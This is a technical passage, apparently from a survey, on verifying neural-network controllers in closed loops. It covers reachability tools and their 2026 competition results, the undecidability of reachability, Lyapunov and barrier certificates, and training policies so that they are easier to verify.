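In small control problems, the plant may cause most of the looseness. Akinwande and colleagues built a verifier, CLIPPER, that either splits a neuron or tightens its enclosure of the plant, depending on which it estimates will improve the bound more. On the standard closed-loop benchmarks, it never split a neuron. The unicycle benchmark's policy has 500 neurons, and only seven were unstable (could be either on or off) in the first pass. So the on/off patterns that make verifying a single evaluation of a network hard in theory are a minor problem for these loops.

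The usual way to handle a curved function is to replace it with a Taylor polynomial, which approximates it around one point, and add an interval that covers the error. This works well on narrow sets, but Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show how it can fail on wide ones. Their simplest example is 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, so at x = 1 each term is 25 times as large as the one before. With a polynomial of degree 10, the enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

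Xie and Alanwar report that switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed some closed-loop results from "unknown" to "proven". The gain is largest for functions with sharp bends, such as the smooth switches that some controllers use to change between modes. There is no gain when the plant's equations are already polynomials, because neither method has to approximate anything.

All of these errors compound with each step. In CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole, the policy acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that most tools fail on CartPole because of this high frequency.

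### What each kind of tool gives up

*Taylor models* represent the reachable set as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the accumulated error. They follow curved motion closely and preserve the current state's dependence on the starting state. But the error interval is still a box and can grow as boxes do. The dependence can also be lost when the analysis passes between the plant and the network. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, observed both problems in rival tools: JuliaReach lost dependencies when it converted Taylor models into zonotopes for the network, and the error intervals of POLAR and Verisig 2.0 grew rapidly. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, symbolically combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds for the network.

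*Polynomial zonotopes* extend the a-and-b notation above with products such as ab and a², so they can describe curved sets. Kochdumper and colleagues' method, which is part of the tool CORA, carries a single polynomial zonotope through both the network and the plant. The number of terms grows at every step, so CORA has to merge the less important ones into independent error terms, losing some dependencies each time. Akinwande and colleagues also found that the method scaled poorly to larger state spaces and networks.

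*Mixed-integer encodings* write several steps of the loop as one optimisation problem, including the on/off state of every ReLU, and use a solver to find the largest and smallest value of each state variable. This preserves the dependencies between variables within the encoded steps. The only approximation is in the plant, whose nonlinear functions are bounded above and below by piecewise-linear ones. These tools are slow and usually need ReLU policies. On a discrete-time version of the unicycle, two of them, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, while CLIPPER completed the proof in 79 seconds.

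*Bound propagation over the unrolled loop* treats T steps as one deep network, in which copies of the policy alternate with copies of the plant. The verifier computes linear bounds from the last step back to the starting state, without enclosing the intermediate states in a new box at each step. The method can run on graphics processors and handles most activation functions. But each nonlinear operation adds relaxation error, and the unrolled network grows with every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applied the method to a camera-based emergency braking system and could unroll at most three steps at a time. On a 100 × 100 grid of distances and speeds, 3,868 cells remained undecided for one controller. CLIPPER later settled 1,116 of them, partly through a separate argument about braking distances that requires no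 analysis of the network.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" for closed-loop verifiers. In 2026 four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, a fast tool based on intervals and polytopes. The organisers ran them on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. Each tool's developers chose their own settings for each benchmark, and the organisers don't rank the results.

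The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The plants evolve in continuous time, and in most benchmarks the policy reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action until the next reading. The tools therefore also have to cover the states between readings.

The table gives times in seconds for successful proofs on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
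|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 227 (smaller starting set) | not proved | none reported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | none reported | unknown |

The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour because it divided the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only when it shrank the range of each of the six uncertain starting values to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

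Network size doesn't explain the difficulty. The quadrotor and attitude-control policies both have three hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the tools verified the attitude benchmark in a few seconds. The quadrotor has twice as many state variables, and six of them start anywhere in a range of width 0.8, while every range in the attitude benchmark has width 0.01. Several other benchmarks also have tiny starting sets. The unicycle starts in a square with sides of 0.05, about ten units from its goal, and the proof doesn't cover other starting positions.

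CORA settled 21 of the 23 instances it reported, but this count includes CartPole, where it reduced the range of every starting variable to 40% of the original, leaving under 3% of the volume of the original starting set.

Spacecraft docking, where the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches its target, remained unsolved, as it had been the year before. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of this limit. The small margin probably matters too. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation breaks the limit immediately. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which greatly widens the margin. CORA's reachable set also "explodes over time", although simulated runs looked stable.

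The competition also includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop problem related to ACAS Xu. Every second, a network advises a pilot on whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach were run on two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. In the first case, they proved the aircraft safe for two of the four initial descent rates and found violations for the other two. In the second, they proved it safe for only one. These proofs don't cover a pilot who responds differently from one second to the next, although the specification requires safety for every possible response.

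Progress since 2025 was limited. The organisers reused the same benchmarks, and nearly the same instances were proved, refuted or left unsettled. The most notable improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40. The navigation benchmark compares two policies for the same robot, one of which is much easier to verify.

### CLIPPER and discrete time

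CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies branch-and-bound to the unrolled loop. It first computes a box for every step. If these boxes are too loose to prove the property, it returns to the step where the check fails and bounds that step directly in terms of the starting state. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate step, whereas a verifier for a single network can split only the inputs and the neurons. With the same number of pieces, splitting at intermediate steps made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone.

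Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the ARCH-COMP systems, after converting the plants to discrete time. Eight of the 12 specifications appear to be true and four are false. CLIPPER certified six of the eight true ones and computed the reachable sets for the four false ones. Akinwande and colleagues count both as solved, for a total of ten. CORA solved eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify four each. Among the true specifications alone, CLIPPER solved six and CORA five.

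No tool succeeded on the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems. CORA was about six times faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and produced the tightest final set on six instances, while CLIPPER did so on two. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping probably explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and the navigation task, because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than the mixed-integer tools on the instances those tools support.

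These results aren't directly comparable with the competition's, because the two studies verify different systems. CLIPPER's version of each plant uses *forward Euler* steps, which assume that the plant's current rate of change stays constant until the next step. This can alter the motion considerably. In the TORA benchmark, a cart on a spring carries a rotating weight that the policy controls. Without the weight, the real cart would oscillate with a constant amplitude. A forward Euler step of length δ multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²), so with half-second steps it triples in five seconds.

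This probably explains why two TORA specifications that the competition's tools proved in continuous time are false in discrete time. The single pendulum's specification is also false in discrete time. CORA proved the attitude and quadrotor properties in continuous time but not in discrete time. Small changes to how the policy acts can also matter. immrax modelled the policy as updating its action continuously, and under that model the single pendulum violates a specification that the other three tools proved.

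One of CLIPPER's six certificates, for the remaining TORA instance, conflicts with the settings listed in the paper. Those settings are steps of one second and a requirement that the cart stay within 2 units of the centre. With one-second steps, a cart starting at 0.65 with speed −0.65 moves to 0, then to about −1.3, then to about −2.7, which is outside the limit. The policy can't prevent this, because the weight changes the cart's speed by at most 0.1 per step. Either the experiment used a different step length or the certificate is wrong.

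The studies also ran the tools differently. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code because it has no discrete-time mode, and they switched off its search for counterexamples. They checked the other tools' settings against those in the competition, which makes the comparison within their study fairer. But CROWN-Reach's four solved instances are little evidence of how it performs on the continuous-time systems it was designed for.

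### Working backwards from the goal

All these methods work forwards from the initial states, so their sets are usually loosest at the end, where the goal often is. Verification can also work backwards from the goal or the unsafe states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions and checks whether the results fit together in the middle.

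The two kinds of specification need different backward sets. To show that the loop avoids the bad states, the verifier computes a set containing every state from which the loop *may* enter them within the remaining steps, and the forward set must not overlap with it. To show that the loop reaches its goal, the verifier needs a set of states from which the loop *must* reach it, and the forward set has to lie entirely inside. This second set has to be an under-approximation, since wrongly including a single state could invalidate the proof. Finding one is awkward because a network's outputs don't determine its inputs. FABRIC estimates a candidate set from sampled states, then uses an ordinary forward computation to confirm that every state in it reaches the goal.

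Backward steps are slow to compute, so FABRIC uses few of them, such as three of the unicycle's 50 steps. For the largest of three unicycle policies, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to cover both the goal and avoidance properties. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal property and 409 for the avoidance property, making it about seven times faster for each and 3.7 times faster for both together. On TORA, where forward analysis takes two or three seconds, FABRIC was slower. On the attitude benchmark, it was up to 1.7 times faster for avoidance but slower for reaching the goal, and proving both took about twice as long as forward analysis alone.

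## Guarantees for unlimited time

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every loop with a ReLU policy whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. Such a problem is called *undecidable*, which is worse than NP-complete because every algorithm for it gives a wrong answer or runs for ever on at least one input.

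The difficulty remains even when the plant is simple. In the proof, the plant copies the action into the state, so the loop keeps feeding the network its own output. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, and there is only one starting state.

### A network that runs a program

The proof uses *two-counter machines*, very simple computers whose memory consists of two counters, a and b, each holding a whole number that is zero or greater. A program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter (unless it is already zero), jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

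Schilling and Zimmermann translate a program into a network that carries out one instruction each time it runs. The state of the loop is (n, a, b), where n is the number of the current line. In slightly simplified form, the network computes a signal for each line i,

s = max(0, 1 − max(0, n − i) − max(0, i − n)),

which is 1 if n = i and 0 for every other whole number n. The instructions follow from this signal:

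- If line i adds 1 to a, the network adds s to a and to n.
- If line i subtracts 1 from a, the network replaces a with max(0, a − s) and adds s to n.
- If line i jumps to line j when a is zero, the network adds s + (j − i − 1) · max(0, s − a) to n. The last factor is 1 only if line i is the current line and a is zero.

The network computes all the lines in parallel, but only the current line has any effect. The loop therefore reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could decide reachability for every loop could also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

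Suppose a program has three lines: line 0 adds 1 to a, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if b is zero, and line 2 stops. If both variables start at zero, the states, written as (line, a, b), are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. Since b stays zero, a grows for ever and the program never reaches line 2.

The result also holds for a network with one wide hidden layer instead of six layers. Schilling and Zimmermann build it by placing the layers side by side, and the loop then needs seven steps to do what the deeper network does in one. This version needs more inputs for longer programs. They describe the value of their encoding as mainly pedagogical, because similar results for recurrent networks date back to the 1990s.

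### What the theorem leaves open

For some plants, an algorithm can still find a violation whenever one exists, though it never finishes if the loop is safe. Such a problem is called *semi-decidable*. One example is a plant that switches between several linear modes, as some models of adaptive cruise control do. If the starting set has flat sides, the reachable set after each step is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, which the algorithm can compute exactly and check for bad states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for a broader class of plants, those that a finite automaton can describe by reading the binary digits of the numbers involved.

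This means that whatever fixed format engineers choose for safety proofs, some safe loops have no proof in it. A computer could list all possible proofs in that format in order of length and check each one. If every safe loop had such a proof, this search would eventually confirm every safe loop. Running it alongside the search for bad states would then decide the safety of every loop, which is impossible.

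But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular loop is safe, and the three-line program is an easy case. If n is 0 or 1 and b is 0, both conditions still hold one step later, because line 0 leads to line 1, line 1 leads back to line 0, and neither line changes b. Both conditions hold at the start, so they always hold, and the loop never reaches line 2. Engineers who can't find a proof for one policy can also train another, an option the theorem doesn't cover.

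The proof does not carry over directly to real computers, because its counters grow without limit, whereas a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A loop with finitely many states must eventually repeat one and then cycle, so running it for long enough settles the question. This is of little practical use, however. Three 32-bit numbers have 2^96 possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to go through them. The real plant's state also isn't stored in 32-bit numbers. Limiting the size of the numbers without limiting their precision doesn't help either, since one of the older results covers networks whose neurons only output values between 0 and 1.

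### One step that covers all steps

The proof about the three-line program relied on an *invariant set*, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. To prove that a set S is invariant, it is enough to check a single step, by showing that g(x) is in S for every x in S. Every later state is then in S too. If S also contains all the starting states and no bad ones, the loop is safe for all time.

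Reachability tools sometimes find an invariant set without searching for one. For the loop x' = 0.5x in the previous section, linear relaxation enclosed the states after one step in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval lies inside the starting interval [−1, 1], so x stays in [−1, 1] for ever. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their errors compound. That claim is too strong for a case as easy as this one, but an enclosure that has loosened over many steps is unlikely to fit inside the starting set.

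The usual approach is to look for a *certificate*, a function that defines an invariant set and makes the one-step check possible.

A *Lyapunov function* is a certificate for stability. It gives each state x a number V(x), which behaves like energy in a system with friction. Let x* be the resting point. For every x in an invariant set S that contains x*, the function must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,

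V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero and the loop converges to x*. The same inequality helps to find S. The states with V(x) < ρ, for some threshold ρ, form a *sublevel set*. If the inequality holds throughout this set, V never increases there, so no trajectory that starts in the set can leave it.

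The cart has a simple Lyapunov function near its resting point at p = 5. With q = p − 5, the loop there is q' = q + v and v' = −q − v. Let

V = q² + v² + 2(q + v)².

After one step, the new q and v add up to zero, and the new value of V is 2(q + v)². So V has fallen by q² + v². This is always at least a fifth of V, so the condition holds with κ = 0.2.

These equations apply only while the network doesn't clip its output, so q + 2v must stay between −1 and 1. The largest sublevel set where this holds is V < 5/7, an ellipse that extends about 0.65 to either side of p = 5. A cart that starts anywhere in this ellipse stays below p = 5.66 for ever. The ellipse includes the small starting box from the previous section, for which even the tightest sequence of boxes reached the wall by the seventh step. But the ellipse is only a small part of the true region of attraction, since the cart also converges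 from rest at p = 0.

A *barrier certificate* is a certificate for safety. It is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state,
- B(g(x)) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant set that contains every starting state and no bad ones. Unlike V, B doesn't have to decrease, so it doesn't show that the loop settles anywhere. A Lyapunov function can also serve as a barrier certificate if one of its sublevel sets contains all the starting states and no bad ones. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses neural networks as barrier certificates and addresses the problem that a certificate may no longer be valid, and may need repair, when conditions change after deployment.

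### Handing the check to a network verifier

Both kinds of certificate turn a question about unlimited time into an inequality that must hold for every state in a region. A network verifier can try to prove the inequality if it treats the policy, the plant and the certificate as one function. To check that V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), it evaluates the policy once, the plant once and V twice. The verifier's errors can't build up over time because it analyses only one step.

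One obstacle is that verifiers work on boxes, whereas a sublevel set can have any shape. Proving the inequality on a whole box around the set would usually be too much to ask, because V may well increase near the corners. Li and colleagues instead prove the following for every x in the box:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

States outside the sublevel set satisfy the first option automatically. g(x) must stay in the box because V may also be below ρ somewhere outside it, where nobody has checked the inequality. The verifier then computes bounds and applies branch-and-bound as it would for a network alone. The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks in the 2026 competition consist of checks like these.

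Disturbances such as wind can be treated as additional inputs. Suppose they raise the bound on the next value of V from (1 − κ)V(x) to at most (1 − κ)V(x) + d. If d is at most κρ, then from any state with V(x) < ρ the next value is still below (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the set of these states remains invariant. For the cart, κρ is 1/7, so disturbances can add as much as 0.14 to the bound at every step. The cart then stays near its resting point but may never settle there.

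V and its decrease both shrink to zero at the resting point, so even a tiny error in the bounds makes the check fail there. Researchers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the point, but then the result no longer establishes asymptotic stability, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) leave out a small sublevel set of V instead of a box, which lets them prove that every trajectory enters the set in finite time and never leaves it.

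### Training the policy and the certificate together

Standard formulas produce a Lyapunov function V for a linear loop, but not for a neural policy. The usual approach for a neural policy is to make V a second neural network and train it together with the policy. Training only tests the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states, so a verifier still has to prove them.

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* trains both networks, V and the policy, until the conditions hold on a sample of states. A search, often based on gradients, then looks for other states where a condition fails and adds them to the sample for further training. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier attempts a proof. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, that state joins the sample and training resumes. Each counterexample can change V, the policy or both.

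Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller, because a random policy may make the loop unstable, and training then tends to fail. They then train V for that policy, and finally train both together. In their most successful design, V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that always gives different states different outputs. This makes V zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, so only the decrease needs to be verified. They divide a square of states into cells and use mixed-integer programming to check the decrease in each cell.

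They then choose a threshold ρ that makes the sublevel set invariant. To do this, they draw a ring around the square, wide enough to contain every state that the loop can reach from the square in one step, and set ρ just below the smallest value of V on the ring. A trajectory that starts in the square with V below ρ can't escape, because it would have to land in the ring, where V is above ρ.

The test system was an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, the angle and the speed of rotation. The policy had 177 parameters and V had 342. All five runs passed verification at the first attempt and took 259 seconds on average, including training. The certified region had an average area of 132, in a training square with an area of 576. Extending the verified square outwards without retraining increased the region's area to 821. The motor can exert about eight times the greatest torque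 that gravity exerts on the pendulum, which makes the task easier.

A neural certificate is not always better than a simple quadratic function, the traditional choice in control engineering. On a second system, a vehicle that follows a circular path, the same neural design certified an average area of 24 in 156 seconds, while a quadratic function certified 56 in 73 seconds.

### Where certificates fail

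The computation needed rises quickly with the number of state variables. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained and verified discrete-time policies for systems with two to eight variables. The table gives the volume of the certified region, its share of the box they searched, and the number of sub-boxes the verifier had to examine after training.

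| System | State variables | Certified region | Share of box | Sub-boxes | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 505 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1.35 | 8% | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 54 | 1% | 154 million | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 0.0000011 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 48 min |

In the last row, the policy has to estimate the quadrotor's state from measurements, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables. The times exclude training, which took between two minutes and two hours. They also depend on reusing sub-boxes from training. Without the reused sub-boxes, the verifier failed to finish the last system in 12 hours.

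The shares make the regions look smaller than they are. In eight dimensions, a region with 0.1% of the box's volume can still be 43% as wide as the box in every direction. The size of the box in the last row is a more serious limitation. Its sides are only 0.1 to 1.3 units long, so the quadrotor has to start very close to its hovering position for the guarantee to apply.

Continuous time is harder because V must decrease at every instant. To check this, the verifier has to bound the gradient of V multiplied by the rate of change of the state, and products are hard to bound tightly. With their two-stage method, Li and colleagues verified systems with two variables in about four seconds each, and the cart with a pole in 21 hours. The region for the cart had a volume of 306, more than 300 times that of the best earlier result they compared it with.

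For a planar quadrotor with six variables, the proof establishes only that one sublevel set is invariant, and it took 58 hours. It required showing only that the Lyapunov function V decreases in a very thin band around the set, because a continuous trajectory can't leave the set without crossing the band. This guarantees that a quadrotor that starts in the set stays there, but not that it comes to rest. For a full quadrotor with twelve variables, there was no proof. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but a search still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.

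The search for a certificate can fail because the loop is unsafe or unstable, in which case none exists, or because the certificate network is too simple. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a single layer of ten neurons was not expressive enough for complex systems. A larger network can represent more certificates but is harder to verify. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for neural barrier certificates rely heavily on SMT solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks.

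Training can also fail when a valid certificate exists, so a failed run does not prove that a system has none. When Li and colleagues left out the first stage of their method and relied on counterexamples alone, every run failed on the cart with a pole and the planar quadrotor, although the full method succeeded every time.

### Starting from an existing proof

For many machines, engineers already know which actions are safe. A car that follows another, for example, must always be able to brake in time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to reuse such knowledge instead of searching for a certificate. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that permits one or more actions in each state. *Differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for proving facts about programs that control continuous motion,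 lets engineers prove that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe for all time. They then only have to show that the network obeys it, which requires no further analysis of the plant.

The cart shows how this works. Let

W = p + ½(v + ½)².

W is never less than p, and it stays exactly the same while the cart brakes as hard as it can (u = −1). So if W is at most 10, the cart can avoid the wall by braking. The envelope permits every action that keeps W at or below 10 after the next step:

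p + v + ½(v + u + ½)² ≤ 10.

Full braking is always permitted, so the cart always has a permitted action. Any policy that obeys the envelope from a state with W ≤ 10 therefore keeps the cart off the wall forever. The network's output u must satisfy this inequality in every state with W ≤ 10.

The two-neuron network violates this condition. In the run that starts from rest at −5, the cart reaches position −2 with speed 3, where W is 4.1. The network then accelerates the cart, which raises W to 11.1. From that moment the crash is unavoidable, although it doesn't happen until five steps later. Checking one action is enough to find the fault. However, the check is stricter than necessary for some starting states. The network is safe from rest at −4, but it still fails the condition, which also covers states that this run never visits.

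Teuber and colleagues automate the step from the envelope to the condition on the network with a tool called ModelPlex, which derives a formula for the actions permitted in each state. A network verifier then has to prove that the network's output satisfies the formula everywhere in the envelope's invariant set. In their cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only when the distance and relative speed satisfy certain conditions. The guarantee applies in continuous time and to trips of any length, as long as the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds.

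Formulas like the one for W contain squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and splits the problem into pieces that an existing verifier can handle. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original formula, so the approximation can't cause a false alarm. On their aircraft example, Mosaic's way of splitting the problem produced about 19,000 separate queries, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

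This example is a collision-avoidance system like VerticalCAS in the closed-loop competition, with a separate network of 270 ReLU neurons for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, and leaving aside "clear of conflict" advisories, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight networks safe with no time limit, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Finding every region of counterexamples took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

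This approach requires someone to find and prove an envelope first, which is realistic for braking cars and aircraft on simple courses but less so for a walking robot. The time required can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and even faster with the number of inputs. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 neurons. But they say the bottleneck for further case studies is that few existing neural policies are safe for unlimited time.

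## Policies trained or built to be easier to verify

How hard a policy is to verify depends partly on how engineers train it. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 closed-loop competition pairs one robot with two policies of the same shape, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The robot starts at rest in a square with sides of 0.2. Six seconds later it must be inside a goal square about three units away in each direction, and it must never enter an obstacle that lies on the straight line between the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy at individual states, produced the first policy. The second came from *set-based training*, which adjusts a policy over whole sets of states at once. Sasaki and colleagues give these times for successful proofs:

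| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | none reported | 33 s |

Both policies meet the specification, but the first is harder to verify because its bounds are looser, and the tools have to split more to compensate. CROWN-Reach divided the starting square into 640 pieces for the first policy and 25 for the second.

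The gain is about 180-fold for CORA but only sixfold for CROWN-Reach. CORA probably benefits more than most tools because its developers also devised the training method, which shrinks zonotopes, and CORA calculates with an extension of zonotopes. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison that included another tool, NNV, which failed on the ordinary policy and took 1,903 seconds on the set-trained one.

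### Training on sets of states

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the method for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Wendl and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. In their setting, a second network, the *critic*, estimates the reward that will follow a given action in a given state, and training adjusts the policy's weights to raise this estimate.

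The set-based version replaces each state s with a box of all states within a distance ε of it in every coordinate. Linear relaxation then gives a zonotope that contains every action the policy could output for any state in the box. For a policy with one action, let c be the centre of this set and d its width. Training maximises

Q(s, c) − (η/ε) ln d,

where Q is the critic's estimate and η is a weight that the designer chooses. The first term rewards good actions, and the second penalises a wide set. The penalty gives each point in the set its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre.

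The width d includes both the real spread of the actions and the verifier's relaxation error, so training reduces both. Narrower ranges inside the network shrink the relaxation error of each neuron and leave fewer neurons unstable. In a loop, a narrower set of actions can also narrow the set of next states, which leaves less error to compound.

But a policy can also have a narrow set of actions because it reacts too weakly. With the policy u = −x, the loop x' = x + 0.5u had a true maximum of 0.5 after one step, and linear relaxation with α = 0.5 gave a bound of 0.75. If training weakens the policy to u = −0.5x, the relaxation error halves from 0.25 to 0.125, but the true maximum rises to 0.75 and the bound to 0.875. The reward term has to counteract this weakening. Wendl and colleagues also tested a variant that penalises the spread of the critic's estimates, so that variation in the actions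 adds to the penalty mainly where it affects the reward.

The method was tested on small tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor straight up. A guaranteed lower bound on the total reward was computed for different sizes of sensor error. CORA could verify the set-trained policies with errors up to nine times as large as for policies trained by other methods.

Those other methods included *adversarial training*, which searches for the most harmful sensor errors and trains the policy on them. This made policies more robust to the errors that the search finds, but it didn't improve the guaranteed bound over ordinary training, because training on a few bad points doesn't constrain what the policy does in the rest of the box.

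*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* applies the same idea to certificates, using it to train and verify barrier functions.

### Reachability analysis inside the training loss

Set-based training covers one action at a time, but Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train on the whole closed loop in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. In every training iteration, they compute a box of reachable states for each step using CROWN, the linear-relaxation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. The bounds of these boxes are differentiable in the policy's weights, so gradient descent can change the weights to move or shrink the boxes.

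One term in the loss measures how far the boxes' centres are from the goal, and others measure how much the boxes overlap with the goal and the obstacles. Another term adds up the volumes of all the boxes. An optional invariance term penalises differences between successive boxes late in the run, which encourages the loop to settle into an invariant set. The method needs no reward from a simulator.

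Chaudhury and colleagues first trained a unicycle policy with 64 neurons. The vehicle starts within 0.1 of the point (0, 1) and must reach a region around (7, 7) while avoiding two obstacles. After training, the boxes CROWN computed reached the goal region in 24 steps without touching either obstacle.

They trained an affine policy, a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, on the same task. Its simulated runs also avoided the obstacles, but its boxes hit one of them, so the proof failed. Linear relaxation adds no error to an affine policy, so all the looseness came from the plant and from drawing a new box at every step. The neural policy was easier to verify than the affine one, which is good evidence that the difficulty doesn't come from neural networks as such.

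Another unicycle experiment compared two weights for the volume term, 4 and 0.05. The resulting policies behaved almost identically, and their true reachable sets were also nearly the same, judging by sampled runs. But CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger weight, which made that policy much easier to verify.

With the invariance term, the box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, so the step-22 box is an invariant set. That box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of 1 unit. The vehicle therefore stays near the goal for ever, but not necessarily in it.

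The largest test used a quadrotor with six state variables and a policy with 96 neurons. The quadrotor can start anywhere in a cube with sides of 1, at speeds of up to 0.5 in each direction, and the boxes reach the goal in 20 steps without touching either of two obstacles. That starting set is much wider than most in the competition, but the plant is easier. It consists of three double integrators with some drag and weak coupling, while the competition's quadrotor has twelve state variables and must tilt to move sideways.

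### Two-level lattice networks

Training can make a policy easier to verify without changing its architecture. Some architectures also have a guaranteed limit on how long verification can take.

The cart's policy from the first section can be written as u = max(−1, min(1, z)). A *two-level lattice network* generalises this form. It computes N linear functions of the state, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. ReLU neurons can do all of this, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Conversely, *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) points out that lattice networks can represent every function that ReLU networks can.

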